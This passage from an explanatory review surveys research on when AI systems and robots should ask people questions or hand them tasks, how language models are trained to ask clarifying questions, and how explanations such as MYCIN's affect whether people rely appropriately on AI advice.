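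$T_R$ is the time the robot expects to need, with failures counted as long delays. $T_H$ is the time the person would need, $\alpha$ is how much more the person's time counts than the robot's, and $p_H$ is the probability that the person will agree to help. The robot learned its own times in a simulator. A language model estimated how long the person would take and, from the conversation so far, how willing they were to help.

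Suppose a step would take the person 10 seconds, their time counts four times as much as the robot's, and they are 80% likely to agree. Giving them the step scores 10 × 4 ÷ 0.8 = 50, where lower is better. If doing the step itself scores 90, the robot asks for help. If a grumpy reply lowers the chance of agreement to 40%, the score for giving the person the step doubles to 100, and the robot tries the step itself.

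The robot treats the person's requests as constraints on the plan. When it can't meet them all, it drops the most recent one and explains what it can't do. In one trial, the robot asked someone on the sofa to cut open a package, and the person told the robot to do it. The robot replied that it could fetch the scissors but not use them, and the person agreed to do the cutting. In a conversation that went badly, the person wanted to flatten some tissue paper in a gift box and asked the robot to lift out a toy car, but the robot kept talking about the lid and the ribbons.

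Eighteen people each worked, in random order, with MICoBot and with a version in which a language model alone divided up the steps. Six people did each task.

| Task | Success with MICoBot | Success with language model alone | Steps done by person with MICoBot | Steps done by person with language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a package and pour it out | 100% | 83% | 27% | 29% |
| Assemble a toy car | 67% | 0% | 60% | 5% |
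| Pack a gift box | 67% | 0% | 35% | 21% |
| All tasks | 78% | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The overall difference in success was significant (p = 0.007), and 78% of participants preferred MICoBot. Over the trials, people went from accepting 55% of its requests for help to accepting 86%.

Much of the advantage probably came from MICoBot's estimates of how well the robot performed each skill. The robot couldn't do four of the eight steps in assembling the toy car. The language model had a list of the robot's skills but no such estimates, so it kept assigning those steps to the robot. This spared the person work, but the task failed every time.

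The user study had no version in which only one side could start a conversation, so it provides little evidence about whether mixed initiative itself helped. Simulations with language models playing the person did include such versions. Results were much worse when only the person could start a conversation, because the robot couldn't ask for help, and only slightly worse when only the robot could.

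### When the person has something to add

The robot needed a lot of help in the toy-car task, but in other tasks, involving the person wastes their time. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that let them control how useful the person was. A language model and a person each had a marker in the same small maze, and the team won as soon as either marker reached the exit. Only one marker could move per turn. The model could move its own marker or give the turn to the person, with or without suggesting a direction.

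At least one marker always started five moves from the exit, and the other started five or seven moves away, so either the person or the model was closer, or they were tied. The model saw the whole maze but wasn't told these distances, and the person saw only the area around their own marker. Li and colleagues also had each model solve 50 mazes alone, to find out whether it needed help.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Involved person first: model closer | Tied | Person closer | Average |
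|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 28.3% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

The three capable models involved the person on 77.5 to 82.5% of first moves when the person's route was shorter, and almost never otherwise. Command R involved the person most often on average, but did so more often when the routes were tied than when the person's route was shorter. It might seem the most collaborative of the four models from the averages alone.

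The evidence is narrow. The four human players also wrote the paper, and a comparison of four models can't show that greater ability causes better choices about when to involve someone. Command R also ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have affected its skill and its choices. No model gave up its first turn without suggesting a direction, which was sensible because the person had a better position but knew less about the maze. The experiment therefore tests whether models hand over a move at the right time, but not whether they would recognise that a person knows something they don't.

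A model's average rate of asking questions doesn't show whether it needed the answers. Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 ask questions during 300 sessions with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but the instructions were missing something in every session. Asking in 52% of them is too much only if the model could often have managed without the answer.

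The total cost can fall even when a person has to answer more questions. In one of Wang and colleagues' calculations, an agent could withdraw its question if it found the answer before the manager replied. This made it worthwhile to ask sooner, and the chance that the manager had to answer rose from 50% to 75%. The total cost, including the manager's time, still fell from 3.60 to 3.55 because the work finished earlier.

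## How language-model assistants learn to ask

A program that uses a value-of-information rule calculates whether each question is likely to help enough to justify the time and effort it takes, but an ordinary chatbot does not. If someone types "small brown bird in a field, what is it?", the chatbot's training determines whether it names a species or first asks a clarifying question, such as whether the chest is striped.

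Most chatbots answer at once, even when a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. More than 95% of responses typically contained an answer. The Claude 3.5 models asked the most clarifying questions, in up to about 5% of ambiguous cases. Yet when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones.

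Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. This may overstate how well the models recognise ambiguity, since they also called many clear questions ambiguous. They may sometimes say "ambiguous" just because someone raised the possibility. The first test also told the models to answer, and all ten models are now old.

### Why chat models answer at once

A common explanation is the way developers collect ratings. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the request about the small brown bird. One identifies a house sparrow and describes its habits, while the other asks about the bird's chest. The rater can't answer the question and never sees the better identification that might have followed, so the question looks like an unfinished answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) propose this explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying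 Questions*, but call it speculation.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had already found some support for it. In UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. The researchers then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, first to imitate example conversations and then on these preferences. At ten points in each stage, they had the model play the supporter in emotional-support conversations and checked whether it asked questions where the human supporter had. This agreement did not change during the first stage but fell as preference training went on. Models trained on human ratings showed a similar decline.

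But the same experiment suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. UltraFeedback's preferences are synthetic, so impatient human raters can't have caused that result. The model also asked hardly any clarifying questions before preference training, and the conversations it had imitated contained few questions. Clarifying questions made up 0.5% of its turns after the imitation stage and 0.9% after preference training, compared with 3% for the human supporters. Follow-up questions, which ask for more detail, did fall, from 20% to 16%.

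Reasoning models may also answer at once for another reason. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) tested them on maths problems with a missing premise or goal. It reports that they asked for the missing information only about half the time, even when explicitly prompted to, though the questions they did ask were mostly on target. If developers train a model only on problems that are complete as stated, the model is never rewarded for asking a question. That could teach it to answer at once even without human raters, although the experiment didn't test this.

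Chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions in real conversations. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to classify messages in logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The chatbots clarified in 2% of their turns and the users in 6% of theirs. The researchers describe this as chatbots clarifying a third as often as humans, but that comparison can mislead because assistants and users have different jobs. In a third collection, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in 2% of turns.

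Users corrected the chatbots in 18% of their turns and the human assistants in 3%. The human assistants also asked far more follow-up questions than the chatbots. The tasks differed, so the gap may partly reflect harder requests, but a low rate of clarification is clearly not a fault in itself.

### Telling the model to ask

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to ask questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes the GATE experiments, in which GPT-4 interviewed people about their preferences and then predicted their choices in new cases. The 388 human participants each dealt with one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it's acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

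Some participants spent five minutes answering GPT-4's yes-or-no questions, its open-ended questions, or its requests to judge invented examples. Others wrote a short paragraph about what they wanted. In the task about articles, further groups labelled examples from an existing collection. The study mainly measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual choices, and how quickly that probability rose during the interview.

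The interviews did better than the written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons that took time into account. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, though the result for moral judgements was not statistically significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. They did not always describe their own preferences accurately. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

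This is early evidence for guided questioning from people rather than simulations, but GPT-4 always had something to find out. Telling a model to ask questions helps less when it must also decide whether to ask. When Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where needed, its follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of turns, compared with 28% for the human supporters. The model's questions still often came at different points from the supporters' questions.

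### Scoring a reply by what happens next

Raters may undervalue clarifying questions because they judge one reply at a time, so Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed having them wait to see what the question leads to. In their method, each user answers the clarifying question, sees the model's next response, and only then says which reply was better. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. Models trained this way scored 4 to 5 points higher on matching users' intended answers than models trained on ordinary preferences. Both training and testing used simulated users.

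Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, an AI model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The program scores the resulting conversations, and training favours replies that lead to high scores. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $f$ the turns that follow and $g$ the user's goal, the value of a reply is

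$$MR(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_f$ means an average over possible continuations. The score of a whole conversation $t$ is

$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S(\text{Extract}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{TokenCount}(t),\, 1] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

The first term extracts the final product, such as a piece of code, from the conversation and compares it with a reference solution $y_g$. The second is a penalty for length, with $\lambda$ setting the penalty per token (a word or part of a word). The penalty can't exceed 1, so a long conversation can still score well overall. In the last term, an AI judge scores the conversation from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement.

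In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other is a question about the user's preferences. A judge that considered only immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. Comparing each reply with the reference solution gave both zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Scoring that looked two or three turns ahead gave the question a much higher score.

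Training on this objective improved a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in tests with simulated users. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the same model prompted to be proactive. Accuracy on maths problems, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Interactivity improved much more, but an AI judge also rewarded interactivity during training, so the model may have learned to ask questions partly because the judge scored them highly.

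A study with 201 real people is more persuasive. They wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of three assistants. Those using the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those using the original and were more satisfied. They also spent less time than those using the prompted version, which one person complained "asked me the same questions over and over". But everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study can't show how someone who wants a quick draft would react to questions.

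The trained model also asked more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with about 15% and 4% for GPT-4o.

### Rewarding the question itself

Reinforcement learning can also reward questions directly. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a simple scheme in which a judge has a list of the details missing from a request. Before the final turn, the model loses 2 points for answering and 0.8 for a question that misses every detail on the list. It gains 0.8 for covering at least one detail and 1 for covering them all. In *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), questions earn a reward only if the final answer is correct.

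Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for what to ask and when to ask. The first measures how much the user's response $u$ helps a fixed copy of the model to predict the right answer $y^*$:

$$IG = \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation with } u) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation without } u)$$

If the response raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3, for a reward of 0.42. The copy stays fixed so the scoring doesn't drift as the model changes.

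The second reward depends on whether the training data marks the original request as ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer.

The result was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones in PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. With only a prompt that let it choose whether to ask, the same model asked more often about clear questions (41%) than ambiguous ones (33%). GPT-4o played the user in all these tests.

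Most requests are clear, so a 26% error rate on them leads to many unnecessary questions. About 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the trained model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

Imitating examples seems to be a poor way for a model to learn to ask questions. Before reinforcement learning, Li, Wu and Meng trained their model on example conversations that contained clarifying questions, and it still never asked one in the tests. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) reports a similar result for a writing task, where reinforcement learning raised Qwen-2.5's score from 0.50 to 0.65, while training on example conversations lowered it to 0.46.

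People also differ in how many questions they will put up with. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) addresses this by training a single model with a range of stated penalties for asking, so that it can ask more or less as the penalty changes.

### Choosing among generated questions

Expected information gain, which the bird programs used to rank their fixed questions, can also be used to rank questions that a language model writes itself. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) describes this method for any task where the model generates possible solutions. Entropy is calculated over those solutions instead of over species.

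*CLAIM* (2026) describes one way to teach a model to ask clarifying questions. Several language models answer the user's request, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy across the groups. The program then generates several clarifying questions and a simulated response to each. The models answer the request again with each response included, and the program keeps the question that reduces the entropy most as training data.

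Suppose a model answers "Who played Annie?" eight times, giving four answers for the 1982 film, two for the 1999 film and two for the 2014 film. The entropy across the films is 1.5 bits. Asking "Which year's film?" should remove all of it. Asking "Do you mean the 1982 film?" has an expected gain of 1 bit, because a "no" leaves two equally likely films. Asking "Would you like her full name?" gains nothing, because the reply doesn't help identify the film.

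The weak point is that the model supplies both the possible answers and the user's likely responses. If the model names the 1982 actress in all eight attempts, the entropy is zero and no question seems worth asking, even if the user meant the 2014 film.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that their value-of-information rule reduces to expected information gain when the only goal is to reach a confident belief and asking questions carries no penalty. Neither condition holds for someone waiting for a delivery plan.

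### Whether newer models ask about what matters

Recent models still have trouble finding questions whose answers would change a decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or scheduling nurses. In each task, a simulated operator knew facts that the request and records left out, and only some of those facts mattered to the decision. In one task, the best plan depended on vehicle 1 being back by 10:00, but a similar deadline for vehicle 2 did not affect it.

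The researchers used optimisation software to measure how much each fact $h$ mattered:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x; \text{without } h),\ \ell(x; \text{with } h)\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss from plan $x$, which ranges from 0 for the best plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. The formula finds the plan with the smallest worst-case loss when the agent doesn't know whether $h$ is true. If the same plan is best either way, $\Delta_h$ is 0 and the question has no value. In a task about blending sweets, knowing a new price for glucose syrup had no value because it lowered profits but left the best recipe unchanged. Knowing a new price for maltose was useful because it changed the best recipe.

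| Model | Questions per task | First plans that wouldn't work | Average loss, first plan | Average loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could usually solve the problems once they had the facts (last column). The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the matching facts that didn't matter. On most of the larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the important facts, no higher than its rate for the unimportant ones.

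The test is harder than real work because one rule lets the operator answer only questions about specific things. An assistant that asks "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, though a real dispatcher would probably mention the 10:00 deadline.

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, and used the results to make the simulation more realistic. After a wrong plan, people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user left it out in only 7%. Tests that rely on such simulated users probably overstate how easily a model can recover from not asking.

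Agents that operate a computer for someone have a related problem. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left out requirements, mostly on tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

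Asking a good question also helps only if the model can use the answer. When a question addressed a missing requirement on an information task, the agent then met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases, partly because the simulated user's answers often added details that weren't in the task. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same weakness in a LLaMA model trained to ask. For ambiguous questions, the model decided correctly whether to ask 96% of the time, but its final answer was right only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for clear questions.

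Some answers become useful only in later tasks. For example, an assistant that learns today that someone never takes early flights can use that next month. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested eight frontier agents on this with synthetic user profiles. Giving the agents the users' standing rules raised accuracy on later tasks by 62 to 77 points, but the agents rarely obtained these rules themselves, even when the researchers prompted or forced them to ask.

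*AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which GPT-5-mini scored lower the more questions it asked. The test used ten tasks from AstaBench, a set of scientific research tasks, and each went from an idea to a finished report. Without a tool for asking the user questions, the model scored 0.39. With the tool and some encouragement, it asked one question across all ten tasks and scored 0.36. When told to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24.

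But every question got the same automatic prompt to continue instead of an answer from a person or a simulated user. The test shows that GPT-5-mini rarely asks unless forced to, and that constant asking may have a downside when it brings no information. It can't show whether real answers would have helped.

### What developers tell their models

Under developers' published rules, models should judge when to ask rather than simply ask more questions. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Zvi Mowshowitz lists this rule as a guideline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI explains that users and developers can override guidelines, so a company could tell its customer-service bot never to ask. Under the rule, the model should weigh the trouble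 a wrong assumption would cause against the trouble of asking. Unless a mistake would be too serious, it should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay of waiting for a person during long autonomous tasks. It can ask a question while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. According to the constitution, a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. The guidance in both documents is close to the expected-value rule but doesn't use numbers.

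### When fewer questions are better

Models often act without facts that would change the result, which is the strongest reason for them to ask more questions. But a model that asks more will mostly add questions that don't help. An AI judge in *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with a simulated user, found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything. Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. The most common flaw overall was packing several questions into one. A reward for covering every missing point at once could easily encourage this.

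Success rates alone don't show whether a model asks too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models on whole conversations and subtracts points for extra turns. K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate but a strongly negative score because it asked so many questions. GPT-4.1, an older model without explicit reasoning, came close to the best possible score. The ranking depends on the penalty for each turn, which should be higher for questions about films than for questions about surgery.

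Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues warn that an assistant that asks many questions may lead people seeking support to reveal sensitive information it doesn't need.

Sometimes an assistant can cover the possibilities without asking. For the small brown bird, it could reply that a striped chest points to a Savannah sparrow and a plain one to Le Conte's. The photographer can then identify the bird by checking its chest, without a second turn. This works when there are two candidates, but with 21 kinds of sparrow it would be quicker to ask.

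## Explaining and recommending after the answers

After asking about the bird's chest, the assistant still has to name the bird and give its reasons, and the photographer has to decide whether to believe it. Even well-chosen questions are wasted if the person accepts a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one.

### MYCIN

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections. Unlike SCHOLAR, which inspired its dialogue, it had to get the answers to its questions from the user. It stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules from experts and worked backwards from the goal of choosing a treatment. To use a rule, it had to check whether the rule's conditions held by applying other rules or asking the user.

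The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a June 1978 session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis. MYCIN did not guide his treatment. The program numbered its requests for information up to 43. The user could answer "unknown", give an answer a certainty from 1 to 10, or change an earlier answer.

In question 35, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help to identify the organism responsible, and listed what it had already established. The infection was bacterial meningitis, a stain had shown no organisms, and the patient was more than ten days old and had not had neurosurgery. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, then under one of MYCIN's rules these facts would be evidence for *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.75 out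 of 1, and for three other bacteria.

The user challenged two of these points by typing HOW and the point's number. For the claim that the infection was bacterial, MYCIN listed seven rules and their strengths. For the patient's age, it cited the user's answer of 34 to question 2. The user then answered yes to question 35.

After eight more questions, MYCIN recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses. The user asked for an alternative without ampicillin. MYCIN offered gentamicin and penicillin, and rated the two plans as equivalent.

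During the session, the user asked MYCIN to explain both its questions and its conclusions. MYCIN explains a question by citing the rule that will use the answer and what it will conclude from it, whereas it explains a recommendation by citing rules it has already applied. When the user asked at the end why MYCIN had treated *E. coli*, it named two rules that had raised its certainty to 0.74 and then to 0.93, along with the last question it had asked before each.

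Both kinds of explanation came from the same record, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues call a history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each point on the tree is a goal, stored with the questions and rules the program used to reach it. Typing WHY moves up the tree, and typing it repeatedly leads to the overall goal of choosing a treatment. Typing HOW moves down towards the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the reply "You said so" ends a chain of reasoning about an organism.

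Explaining a question helps the person judge whether it is worth answering and catch a false assumption before it affects the advice. But a person who can see where each answer leads might slant their answer towards the diagnosis they already favour. Explaining a recommendation is supposed to help the person decide whether to follow it.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's history of the work, traces the program's explanations to a debugging command that displayed the current rule as code. The team translated the rules into English so that doctors could read them too. They later surveyed 200 physicians, who considered good explanations the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. The history lists five reasons for a program to give explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Doctors are morally and legally responsible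 for what they do, so they have to understand the advice. They sometimes also need persuading that it is right, though a persuasive explanation helps only when the advice is correct.

MYCIN's explanations were also shallow, because it could show which rule it had used but usually not why the rule was true. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* criticises this, arguing that the rules condensed a deeper knowledge of disease that the program lacked. A doctor could therefore check whether a rule fitted the patient, but needed their own medical knowledge to judge whether the rule was true.

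### Whether explanations help people judge advice

Many experiments have found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than the people and would have done better alone than the person and AI did together. An explanation could therefore improve results just by making people agree with the AI more often.

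They removed this advantage by choosing examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some people worked alone, and others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument for an answer. Each group had about 100 people, who were paid more for being accurate.

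People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, which is called complementary performance. On beer reviews, for example, they were 89% accurate, compared with 82% for people alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve performance. Accuracy with highlighted phrases was 88%, and phrases picked by a human expert did not help significantly more than those picked by the AI.

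The overall averages hid two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. The explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews the AI got wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw obvious errors and learned to rely on the AI less.

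They also tested a version that, when the AI's confidence was low, highlighted the best evidence for the other answer as well as for the recommended one. People then agreed less often with the AI's uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts a recommendation still has to be able to work out the right answer.

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it had an explanation, and whether it linked to sources. Explanations again increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance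 on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, although only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

Explanations and sources also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. In a mixed-initiative exchange, a person who is satisfied with an explanation may stop before challenging anything.

An overall improvement can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that draws on several types of data. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 75%. People overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them, not a significant difference. By the study's main measure, explanations improved people's reliance on the AI. But the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the experiment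 gives no evidence that people became better at telling the two apart. If an AI is usually right, accepting its advice more often will raise a person's score.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. "Savannah sparrow, because the chest is striped" is easy to check against a photograph for someone who can see the chest. "Savannah sparrow, because the overall shape is typical" is much harder to check, and someone who can't identify sparrows may have to trust it.

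### Designs that keep people thinking

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into two groups. Some help people understand the system and how reliable it is, for instance through explanations or confidence scores. Others get people to weigh the evidence themselves.

Cognitive forcing, which belongs to the second group, interrupts people's automatic acceptance of advice so that they have to think about the problem. A program might require the person to answer before it shows its own answer, or withhold information for a while. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. It also describes an earlier experiment in which having people consider why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations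 did. But people tended to find the most effective designs the most frustrating or cumbersome.

Forcing people to pause doesn't always work, because they may not use the time to think. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which none of the three forcing designs reduced the bias from AI recommendations. The designs did especially badly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

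The program can also phrase its explanation as a question, asking whether a conclusion follows from the evidence instead of stating that it doesn't. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment in which people spotted logically flawed statements more accurately when the AI's feedback was phrased as a question than when it explained the flaw directly. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes the same finding as evidence that a language model can coach people in critical thinking. It also mentions a programming tutor that gives hints and counter-questions rather than full solutions.

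These questions have a different purpose from clarifying questions. If a program asks "Is the chest striped?" because it can't see the chest, the answer improves its recommendation. If it asks "Does a striped chest rule out Le Conte's sparrow?", it may already have the answer, as SCHOLAR did, and be asking to make the photographer think. Evidence that questions meant to make people think improve their judgement doesn't show that clarifying questions do. *Thinking Is Not Writing* also cautions that the experiment tested short statements, and that longer writing tasks need further study.

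### A quiz with unreliable teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people who made a first guess before receiving advice in a competition. They ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The systems used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They played under nicknames, so the players had to learn from experience which ones to trust.

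In one part of the game, the human players on a team agreed on an answer before they saw anything from their two AI teammates. The program recorded this answer without revealing whether it was right. It then showed each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and the players chose a final answer.

For one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and they correctly said nitrogen. One AI reasoned properly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The players kept their answer.

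| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 43% |
| One of the two AI answers, picked at random | 59% |
| The better AI answer, picked with hindsight | 78% |
| Players' final answer | 82% |

The final answers were better than those of the players or the AI systems alone. Players gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases where this could have happened, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. They also improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, the players' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

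Agreement with an AI misled players more than disagreement did. When players' first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same answer, they failed to switch to a correct answer 64.5% of the time, up from 3.9%. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, players abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time.

Decisions that players based on the confidence scores were right only 52% of the time, partly because each system calculated confidence differently. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped more, and players who saw them were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players also tended to trust explanations with superficial features, such as quotations and wording similar to the question, although coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the AI was right.

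The study gives encouraging evidence that people can use unreliable advice well, but little evidence that guessing first was the reason. Every team guessed first, so there is no comparison with teams that saw the advice immediately. The players were also skilled, motivated and able to discuss each answer with teammates, whereas someone asking a chatbot about a lease usually has none of these advantages.

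### What people check after answering questions

Most research on clarifying questions measures whether the answers improve the recommendation. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at what people do with the recommendation. They recruited 180 people online and randomly assigned half to an assistant that asked two questions before making its recommendation. The other half got a recommendation straight away.

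Each person worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as planning a trip to New York or choosing an apartment. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference the person hadn't stated. In one scenario, someone needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they preferred to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

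The researchers wrote the paragraphs of each response in advance so they could control the faults. Each person saw three responses, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. A faulty response about the lock might suggest self-installation, as the person had requested, but with a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could check the response against them to find the fault. They could then accept the response unchanged, or mark paragraphs for revision and write what they wanted to ask.

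| | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted response unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Mean time reviewing response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Mean time evaluating it afterwards | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | Yes |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | No |
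| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 66% | No |
| Named the fault in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Later reported noticing the fault | 50% | 40% | No |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also felt less need to double-check the responses, although they did not report significantly more trust in the assistant. Their average confidence in using a response unchanged rose from 61 to 68 out of 100, but the rise was not significant for faulty responses alone.

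With the questions, people asked for something closer to their own tastes after 11% of responses, down from 19%, presumably because the assistant had already catered for those tastes. Some of the extra acceptance was therefore sensible. But acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct responses and 13 for faulty ones, so people were hardly any better at telling them apart. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern for explanations.

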